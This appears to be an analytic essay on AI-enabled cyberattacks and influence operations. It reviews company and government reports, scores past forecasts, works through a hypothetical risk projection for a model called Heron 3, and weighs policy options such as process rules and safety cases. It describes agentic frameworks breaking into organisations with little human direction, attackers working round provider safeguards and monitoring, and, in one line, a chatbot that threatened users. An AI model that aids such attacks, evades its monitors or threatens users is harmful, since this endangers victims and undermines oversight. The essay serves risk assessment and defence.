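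Anthropic projected from this one case that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to mount large attacks of the same kind. For some months there was little wider evidence of this. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group was still describing productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic described the most advanced case it knew of, while Google described what attackers more commonly did. The common cases were the better guide to misuse over the next few months, but by the following autumn the advanced case had become more representative.

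### An unknown flaw, and the months after it

In October 2025 OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive capabilities. Seven months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that criminals had an exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The exploit was a zero-day, meaning that it used a flaw the software's makers did not know about. It let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for administering computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the exploit first, so the case is stronger evidence of what they had prepared than of any harm.

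Google had no chat log, so it inferred AI's involvement from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google was highly confident that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It noted that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that conventional scanning tools tend to miss and the best language models are good at spotting.

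Google did not name the model that the criminals had used, so OpenAI's finding could still be true of its own models, but it was no longer true of AI in general. One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that nobody does something, but estimating how often it happens requires many more. So neither the exploit nor the JadePuffer ransomware case of July 2026 shows how many other criminals were doing the same.

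Google's next report came out on 8 September. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, said it warned that hackers were using agents to automate stages of their attacks with less human direction. Readers could easily take the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, as a stronger claim. An attacker who can try thousands of targets with ordinary methods has gained reach, but may still lack a state agency's ability to break into a well-defended ministry.

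### The attacks of autumn 2026

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, began using an agentic framework called ARTEX on 17 October. Over 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them and installed a backdoor. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before, so it could not have predicted this from its own record of the group.

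ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Most of the campaign would therefore not have appeared in the logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose reports had shaped public expectations.

People still directed the work. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, much as Anthropic had described a year earlier. Kaspersky investigated a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After installing an agent, they needed only three or four days to take over the accounts that controlled the whole network.

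Google then reported an intrusion that it believed nobody had directed, the first such case its analysts knew of. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' system, exploit_agent, compared software before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet installed it. Somebody still had to build the system and perhaps choose its targets, so "fully automated" describes the intrusions better than the whole operation.

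In September, reports said that agents were automating stages of attacks. If Google is right about exploit_agent, a case published ten weeks later contradicted any projection that people would remain involved in each intrusion.

Google also described the tools' weaknesses. Matthews reports that the tools often left recognisable traces and that some of their exploits failed. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, according to Otto. Counting them would therefore greatly overstate what attackers could do, though attackers may need only a few working exploits.

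#### Old weaknesses and a marked rise

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Martin reports that the agency found attackers still exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that provided nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency nevertheless credited the tools with "an uplift in capability", because they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. Ten days earlier, its chief technology officer had made a similar point in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), which called the flaws well understood but warned that organisations without strong discipline could be overwhelmed, and described such attacks as "the new normal".

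The claim that AI had not given attackers fundamentally new methods was still mostly true in late 2026, almost three years after the Microsoft and OpenAI findings, but the inference that AI would therefore make little difference had proved wrong.

The size of the rise is less clear, because "marked" is not a figure and detection probably improved at the same time. These frameworks are noisy, and on 30 October Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on responding to them, so more investigators would have known what to look for from then on. Some of the increase could be attacks that they would previously have recorded without mentioning AI.

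Switzerland's first cases illustrate the difficulty. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes five confirmed attacks, four of which succeeded. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Swiss cybersecurity agency received all five reports within days of one another, but the attacks may have been more spread out, and victims of earlier attacks may not have realised that an AI agent was responsible.

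The agents' success rate was 80% in Switzerland, but in the Vapor Panda campaign CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside fewer than 5% of the targets. This gap is probably due more to how the cases were discovered than to Swiss defences. The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. CrowdStrike had evidence from the attackers' side, which would include targets that kept the attackers out, and it may have missed some successful break-ins. Neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that the next attack will succeed.

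Better detection is still unlikely to explain the whole rise. Italy's national incident response team also described agents breaking into many systems within a few hours, and it had observed some of the cases itself. Three governments and several companies saw a similar pattern in different victims, and they did not all have the same reasons to exaggerate it.

### How official forecasts fared

Britain's NCSC is unusual in having published dated forecasts with fixed terms for probability. On the British government's scale, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means 25 to 35%. Its assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 included these four judgements:

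| Published | Forecast | Likelihood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Impact rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | No well-documented case |
| May 2025 | AI further shortens the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain | Fits the attacks of late 2026 |
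| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks occur before 2027 | Unlikely | Possibly one, in 2026 |

The first forecast is hard to score. In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) already described criminals as "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", almost exactly what it had predicted. But the agency helped with 430 incidents in the year to August 2024 and 429 in the next, so by that measure volume barely changed. The number it classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. AI may have contributed to that increase, but these totals don't separate attacks that depended on AI from attacks that would have happened anyway.

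The last forecast is the most informative because events could clearly prove it wrong. Whether they did depends on what counts as "advanced". Exploit_agent ran without a person directing each step, but it targeted flaws that software makers had already fixed. If that counts as advanced, the NCSC's forecast failed about six weeks before the end of the period it covered.

Even then, it would be unfair to conclude that the agency forecasts badly. It had given the event roughly a 30% chance, and about three in ten such events should happen if its probabilities are accurate. Readers who took "unlikely before 2027" to mean they could ignore the possibility until then would have been mistaken.

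The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* describes another NCSC warning, which advised preparing for a surge of urgent software updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. Consistent with this, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. If such cases occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. The underlying rate probably rose, although zero-days can come in clusters and the count does not show who used AI to find them.

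The Swiss attacks are already an ambiguous test of the agency's newest forecast. In November 2026, the same month the attacks came to light, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If breaking into an operator's computers counts as such an attack, two years looks like more time than needed. If the forecast means cutting off electricity or water, the Swiss cases support it much less, since they caused no major disruption.

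The observation that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses may not hold for long either. A week after making it, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. This is evidence of capability, not misuse. But if attackers get models that can do the same, a record from autumn 2026 will be a poor guide to which weaknesses they exploit.

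### The elections of 2024

The best-known early expectations about influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, were too high. About half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, voters in New Hampshire got automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, 20 technology companies pledged to work against deceptive AI content in the year's elections.

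The expected surge in AI-generated election misinformation did not happen in 2024. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election-related and other political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

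OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models in October 2024. It had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations since the start of the year, including cyber operations, and had seen none of them use its models to build a viral audience.

These findings are reassuring about large effects but not small ones. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could miss an operation that moved the vote by half a point, which could decide a close election. Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to rate on Meta's platforms, so it leaves out most private messages. "No measurable effect" was a fair summary of the evidence, but some readers took it to mean "no effect".

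### Influence operations since then

In its May 2026 report disclosing the zero-day exploit, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that none of the attempts it had seen to use AI for influence operations had created breakthrough capabilities. The finding covered only people who asked Gemini for help with articles, other material or code, and Google had not found that content in circulation.

Google also tracks influence operations on the open internet, where it found some change. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that had long impersonated news organisations, had probably cloned the voices of real journalists and added them to genuine video. Google saw this as an improvement to an old tactic. Operators in general were getting better at building tools to support their work and were using more AI-generated narration.

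Google's November 2026 report again covered state-backed groups and others who used AI to create fake identities and political content, as Matthews notes. This shows that they were still using AI, but not that they were persuading more people.

The best evidence that propagandists have gained from AI concerns their output. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University studied a propaganda site with links to Russia that had begun using OpenAI's GPT-3. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Cyberattackers have similarly been able to do more of the same at lower cost. This led to a marked rise in attacks, but no one has measured a comparable result for propaganda.

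### Why the two conclusions aged differently

The most plausible explanation is that AI relieved a shortage that was limiting cyberattacks but not the one that was limiting influence operations. A hacking group needs skilled people to search networks, try one route after another and keep track of what they have learned, and agents can now do much of that work. Propagandists already had plenty of cheap writers. Most propagandists lack an audience that will notice and believe them, and more articles don't provide one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda explained the missing surge in phishing in much the same way.

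Fast feedback, which helps hackers, probably matters too. Nobody can tell within seconds whether an article has changed a reader's vote, so a propagandist's agent has less to learn from. A break-in also requires many steps in a row to work, so a modest improvement in agents can produce a sudden rise in successful break-ins.

Some of the difference, though, comes from judging the two fields by different standards. In cyberattacks, investigators asked whether anyone had done something novel, and a single case could change the answer. With influence operations they usually asked about effects on large numbers of people. Putting both questions to both fields makes the contrast smaller:

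| | Has anyone done something new with AI? | Has AI clearly increased the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, by June 2025 | Yes, since about September 2026 |
| Influence operations | Yes, by January 2024 | Not as far as anyone has shown |

Judged by whether the misuse was new, the conclusion that AI had little impact on influence operations stopped holding before the similar conclusion about hacking did, when a cloned voice was used in New Hampshire. Judged by effects, both conclusions were still defensible in May 2026, and the evidence that the two have diverged is only a few months old. Success in hacking is also easier to observe, because a victim may find a backdoor, whereas people rarely know which post changed their mind.

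The conclusion about influence operations could also stop being true without much warning. It rests mostly on articles, images and videos made for broad audiences. If operators began using agents to hold long personal conversations with thousands of people, they would no longer need any single message to spread. The failure of earlier content to go viral would then be poor evidence about whether they would succeed.

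### What a hand-picked record can establish

We can't calculate how often such conclusions fail from these examples, because they are a biased sample. People remember them because a prominent company published them or because later events made them out of date. Suppose companies had published 50 reassuring findings since 2019, and readers' projections from five of them had failed within two years, a failure rate of 10%. If commentators kept discussing all five failures but only five of the 45 successes, a review of those ten cases would put the rate at 50%.

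The cases are also not independent. Six are Google reports on the same subject, and Google widened its evidence from Gemini to the whole industry over the series, so they are closer to one continuing investigation than to six separate tests. Several others come from companies describing misuse of their own models or from firms that sell protection against the attacks they report. The rise of late 2026 is better supported than the earlier cases because government agencies and victims also reported it. All the cases come from a period when models improved very quickly, and similar conclusions might last longer if progress slowed.

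Selection matters much less when testing a claim that something never happens, because one confirmed case is enough to refute it. APT28's malware showed that a finding about Gemini did not hold for every model, regardless of how an investigator came across it. The record also shows that people have both underestimated and overestimated harm. Someone who had revised every expectation of harm upwards since 2019 would have been better prepared for the cyberattacks of 2026, but their expectations about the 2024 elections would have been even less accurate.

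## How to make a projection and act on it

Goldstein and Sastry suggested addressing the projection problem by asking people for forecasts. They mention large surveys of AI researchers and the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, consider one another's reasoning and then answer again. Forecasters can take account of things that no record of misuse covers, such as an unreleased model or a planned law. A Delphi panel also records its reasons, so if the forecast fails, someone can work out which reason was wrong.

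Goldstein and Sastry were cautious about how well this works. They cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most papers got fewer than half of their forecasts right. They note that experts had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

### How forecasts of AI have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

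| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
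| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers also underestimated its progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

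Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Todd thinks their own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may also prove too high.

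These misses are not independent, because one acceleration in AI progress could have caused most of them. Forecasters who now double all their estimates to compensate would be assuming that the acceleration will continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

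Based on what the experts had said, their estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed a different group about Active Site's laboratory trial, the median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups may have disagreed, or people may react more strongly to a capability when they are asked to imagine it than when it arrives.

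The second group's median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the trial's core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%, though the groups were too small to establish that superforecasters are better at such questions. Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

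AI systems can now make forecasts too, much more cheaply than a panel of experts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In the latest tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of the ten best bots, a gap well within chance (*p* = 0.935). However, Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and most questions about misuse are conditional, such as how attacks will change if a company releases a model.

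### Extending a trend

Another approach is to plot how capability has changed and extend the line. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking for simple mathematical relationships that would predict how useful larger models will be for a given misuse. A trend is easy to check, because anyone can fit it to data up to last year and see whether it predicts this year's.

A projection depends heavily on the shape of the trend line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that has gone from 2% to 4% should next reach about 8%, not 6%. Todd had not fully appreciated this. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts were too low because the new trend continued.

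Even a correct trend in test scores may be a poor guide to real attacks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably get about 60% of similar questions right, but attackers don't draw their tasks from that set. A sudden advance can also follow a smooth trend without warning.

Trends are most useful for estimating when a capability will arrive. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted models at cyberattacks. If that gap holds and a trend suggests that hosted models will reach some level of hacking ability in March 2027, people will be able to run equally capable models without a provider's oversight starting sometime between July and October 2027. The trend can't be used to estimate how many people will want to do so.

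### A cyber risk model, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect test scores to actual harm. They estimated the expected damage from a type of attack in a year as a product:

damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $100,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

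Murray and colleagues began by choosing nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable states conducting espionage. They favoured attacks that were already common and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably. Their results therefore can't show how often AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

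Next they divided each attack into stages from a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They assumed that every stage they included had to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the previous one. They estimated these chances and the other three factors for each scenario, assuming AI gave attackers no real help. Attackers seldom publish their failures, so much of this baseline relies on patchy data and reviewers' judgement.

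The measure of AI capability comes from two tests: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. For each factor and level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

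This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the imaginary experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times larger.

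Finally, Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values, then repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, who expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because errors in the factors multiply. If each of the four factors is 30% too high, the total is almost three times what it should be (1.3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.9).

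The inputs describe different things:

| Input | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|
| Score on Cybench or BountyBench | The AI model |
| Number of actors | Threat actors |
| Attempts per actor | Threat actors |
| Chance of success at each stage | The AI model, the actors' skill and the defences |
| Damage per success | The victims and the attackers' aims |

Only the test scores are measurements of AI. The estimates of how many people would attack, and how often, are guesses about how people would respond to a better score. The experts disagreed far more about quantities like these than about the chances of success, though perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%.

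The inputs don't include how long attackers take to adopt AI. Murray and colleagues calculated how much risk is added when AI is "fully used by all threat actors", and assumed that safeguards don't stop anyone. They also left out new defences because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The results are therefore more useful for estimating how much harm could occur once attackers are making full use of a model than for predicting next year's damage.

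A simple correction would be to multiply the projected increase in damage by the share of attackers who both use the model and get past its safeguards. Suppose damage would rise from $10 million to $30 million if every attacker had full use of the model. If 14% have it after a year, the expected damage is $10 million + 0.14 × $20 million = $12.8 million, provided those attackers are typical.

### Why misuse is harder to forecast than capability

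Someone can correctly forecast that the next model will double attackers' chance of success and still know little about how many people will try, which model they will choose or whether its safeguards will stop them. The misuse rate depends on all of these. Todd and most other forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far, even though many of them badly underestimated the technology.

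Forecasters also get much better feedback about capability, because test scores come out within days of a model's release. A forecast that criminals will use AI to break into 200 organisations may never be clearly settled, because the recorded number depends on the detection rate. If investigators found only a third of the break-ins, a correct forecast could appear wrong. People who write forecasting questions about misuse should therefore specify which count will settle them, and ask separately about the detection rate.

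### A projection from start to finish

A hypothetical provider plans to release a hosted model called Heron 3 on 1 January 2027 and to withdraw Heron 2 the same day. It wants to know how many organisations attackers will break into with Heron 3 in each half of 2027.

The evidence comes from Heron 2. From June to November 2026, the provider confirmed 30 break-ins in which attackers had used it. In a test, the monitoring team found 40% of the accounts that imitated attackers. The analyst lowers this rate to 30% for real attackers, which puts the true number of break-ins at about 100. The analyst then lists what will be different.

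| Difference | Central estimate | Plausible range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | × 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Heron 3 completes twice as many simulated break-ins |
| Actors | × 1.5 | 1 to 2.25 | Attack software has spread to more people |
| Access | × 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | Heron 3 has identity checks and stricter classifiers |
| Defences | × 0.8 | 0.64 to 1 | Defenders got Heron 3 a month early |

The central estimates multiply to 1.2, so the analyst expects about 120 break-ins per half-year once attackers have fully adopted Heron 3. Attackers will first have to adapt their tools and look for ways past the new safeguards. The analyst assumes use will rise steadily from nothing to its full level over six months, which gives 60 break-ins in the first half of 2027 and 120 in the second.

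If the detection rate stays at 30%, the provider will record 18 break-ins in the first half-year, compared with 30 for Heron 2. It could easily conclude that the new safeguards had cut misuse by 40%. In the second half-year it will record 36.

#### The range

Taking the lowest value for everything, and then the highest, would give a range of 14 to about 1,000 for the second half of the year. All the estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so this is too wide. The true values for the starting count, model and actors could each plausibly differ from the central estimate by a factor of 1.5, access by a factor of 2 and defences by a factor of 1.25. If the errors are independent, the combined factor *F* is:

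*F* = exp(√(3(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.25)²)) ≈ 2.75

Dividing and multiplying 120 by 2.75 gives a range of about 44 to 330. This range has a 90% chance of containing the true value if each of the individual ranges does and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The range for the first half of the year is about 20 to 180, which includes another factor of 1.5 for uncertainty about the lag.

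The errors may not be independent, since a more useful model would probably attract more attackers. If the errors in the model and actor estimates were perfectly correlated, the second-half range would widen to about 38 to 380. The access estimate contributes almost half of the uncertainty, so testing the safeguards more thoroughly would improve the projection more than refining any other estimate in the table.

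A wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose each break-in costs the victim $200,000, and an extra check on new accounts would prevent half of the break-ins but cost legitimate users $5 million per half-year. The check is worth having if there would otherwise be more than 50 break-ins per half-year. The analyst's figures imply about a 61% chance of that in the first half of the year and about 92% in the second. Some of the attackers the check stops would move to other models, so the benefit would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

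#### What would change it, and when to look again

The analyst should write down in advance which observations would change the projection:

- **The count in the first three months.** The projection implies four or five recorded break-ins by the end of March, and about 13 at the top of the range. With 14 or more, the provider should review the projection immediately. If there are none, the analyst should lower it, because that would have only a 1% chance under the central estimate but a 22% chance at the bottom of the range.
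- **A dependable way past the safeguards.** If one spreads among attackers, the access factor goes to 1 and the projection for the second half-year doubles to 240.
- **A new test with imitation accounts.** If the monitoring team finds a different share of them, each recorded case stands for a different number of real ones.
- **An equally capable open-weight model.** Attackers whom the safeguards stop would then have somewhere else to go, and counts of Heron 3's misuse would become a poor guide to the total.

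The last of these also suggests a review date. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, an open-weight model could match Heron 3 as early as May, so the analyst sets the review for 1 May 2027 even if nothing unusual has happened by then. The projection expires at the end of the year, after which nobody should cite it without redoing the estimates.

### Whether to act before misuse appears

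Governments face the same uncertainty with more at stake, and researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for before acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and unprecedented harms have no record to study. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the method behind the rule of three, nine successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

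Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. They propose 15 objectives, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. One objective, regular reports on how people use a model after release, would supply much of the information a projection needs. Of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025, only the European Union had fully adopted it.

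The case for demanding evidence before restricting open-weight models starts with the benefits that restrictions would reduce. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these models spread power more widely, reduce market concentration and make research easier. Restricting them would certainly sacrifice some of those benefits to prevent harm that might never occur. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven kinds of misuse attributed to these models and found that most of the studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk compared with closed models or older technology.

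*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a proposed six-step assessment of the risk that open models add. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and presents evidence of what an open model adds. The analyst then considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

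#### How each side can reply

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that process rules are much less burdensome than bans, and that major developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. Some critics fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is supposed to inform policy in this way.

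This reply works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A duty to report how people use a model is mostly paperwork for a company with logs, but a developer that has published its weights may be unable to comply, so the duty could amount to a substantive restriction on releasing weights.

Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can answer the warning that evidence may come too late by saying that nobody has to wait until people are harmed. Experiments and experience with earlier technologies also count as evidence of marginal risk, and the framework asks analysts to state what they don't know. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who helped develop the framework, have since put more emphasis on preparation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call for a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience. Resilience depends less on getting a projection right,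 since a company that fixes flaws promptly is safer whichever model attackers use.

Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be speculative to some degree, so a strict demand for proof could never be met in time. The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk compared with the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows comparison with an older technology such as web search, which can avoid this problem only if analysts use the same baseline each time.

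Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not mention that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. This is a good reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Companies that already dominate the market might equally benefit from rules that burden open-weight competitors.

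The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani all worked on *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a confident answer about AI and biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do until both are available.

Part of that disagreement comes down to a comparison. Acting early is worthwhile if:

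*q* × *H* × *T* > *C*

Here *q* is the probability of the misuse, *H* is the harm it would do each month, *T* is the number of months between its start and an effective response, and *C* is the cost of acting early. Suppose *q* is 10%, *H* is $20 million and *T* is 18 months. Early action would then be worth up to $36 million, depending on how much of the harm it prevented. People who call the harm speculative are disputing *q*, and those who worry about losing open models are disputing *C*. Faster incident reporting reduces *T*. If it cut *T* to nine months, an early restriction would be worth imposing only if it cost less than $18 million. Process rules like those Casper and colleagues want would therefore strengthen the case for waiting before imposing substantive ones.

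The comparison is much less useful for a catastrophe that could happen all at once. Most of the harm might occur in the first month, so a quicker response would prevent little of it, and the answer would depend on small disagreements about a tiny *q*.

### Conditional commitments and safety cases

In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to add particular safeguards or hold back a model's release if tests show the model can do some dangerous thing. This lets the developer respond to the model's capabilities without restricting it in advance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that AI companies have set for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers a model that can automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Amazon's threshold is based on marginal risk, counting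 only help beyond what other public tools and research provide.

Jackson and colleagues find that company thresholds typically aren't based on specific accounts of how an attack would cause harm. They recommend Bayesian networks, which link the stages of a threat by probabilities and let analysts revise the whole estimate when new evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues add that a commitment triggered by a test score isn't based on a measure of risk, so nobody can tell whether the promised safeguards reduce the risk enough.

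Commitments also depend on tests finding the capability. Companies often rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to Barnett and Thiergart, these arguments often assume that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it, and that warning signs will appear before dangerous capabilities do. For misuse, the first assumption is reasonable only if testers can get more out of the model than attackers can. That is difficult with a hosted model and harder with an open-weight one, because attackers can work on it as freely as testers can.

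A developer can make a safety case more reliable by stating what observation would refute each assumption and setting a date to check for it, as in the Heron 3 example. The record of misuse then supports one part of the argument for a limited time. If a check refutes an assumption, the developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model.

Developers of open-weight models can't recall what people have already downloaded, so their safety case has to hold for as long as people keep using the model, including with better software that doesn't exist yet. They could host the model for six months first and publish the weights only if they saw little misuse. That would show who tried to misuse the model and what they tried to do with it, but those people would have faced safeguards and monitoring that anyone who downloads the weights can avoid.
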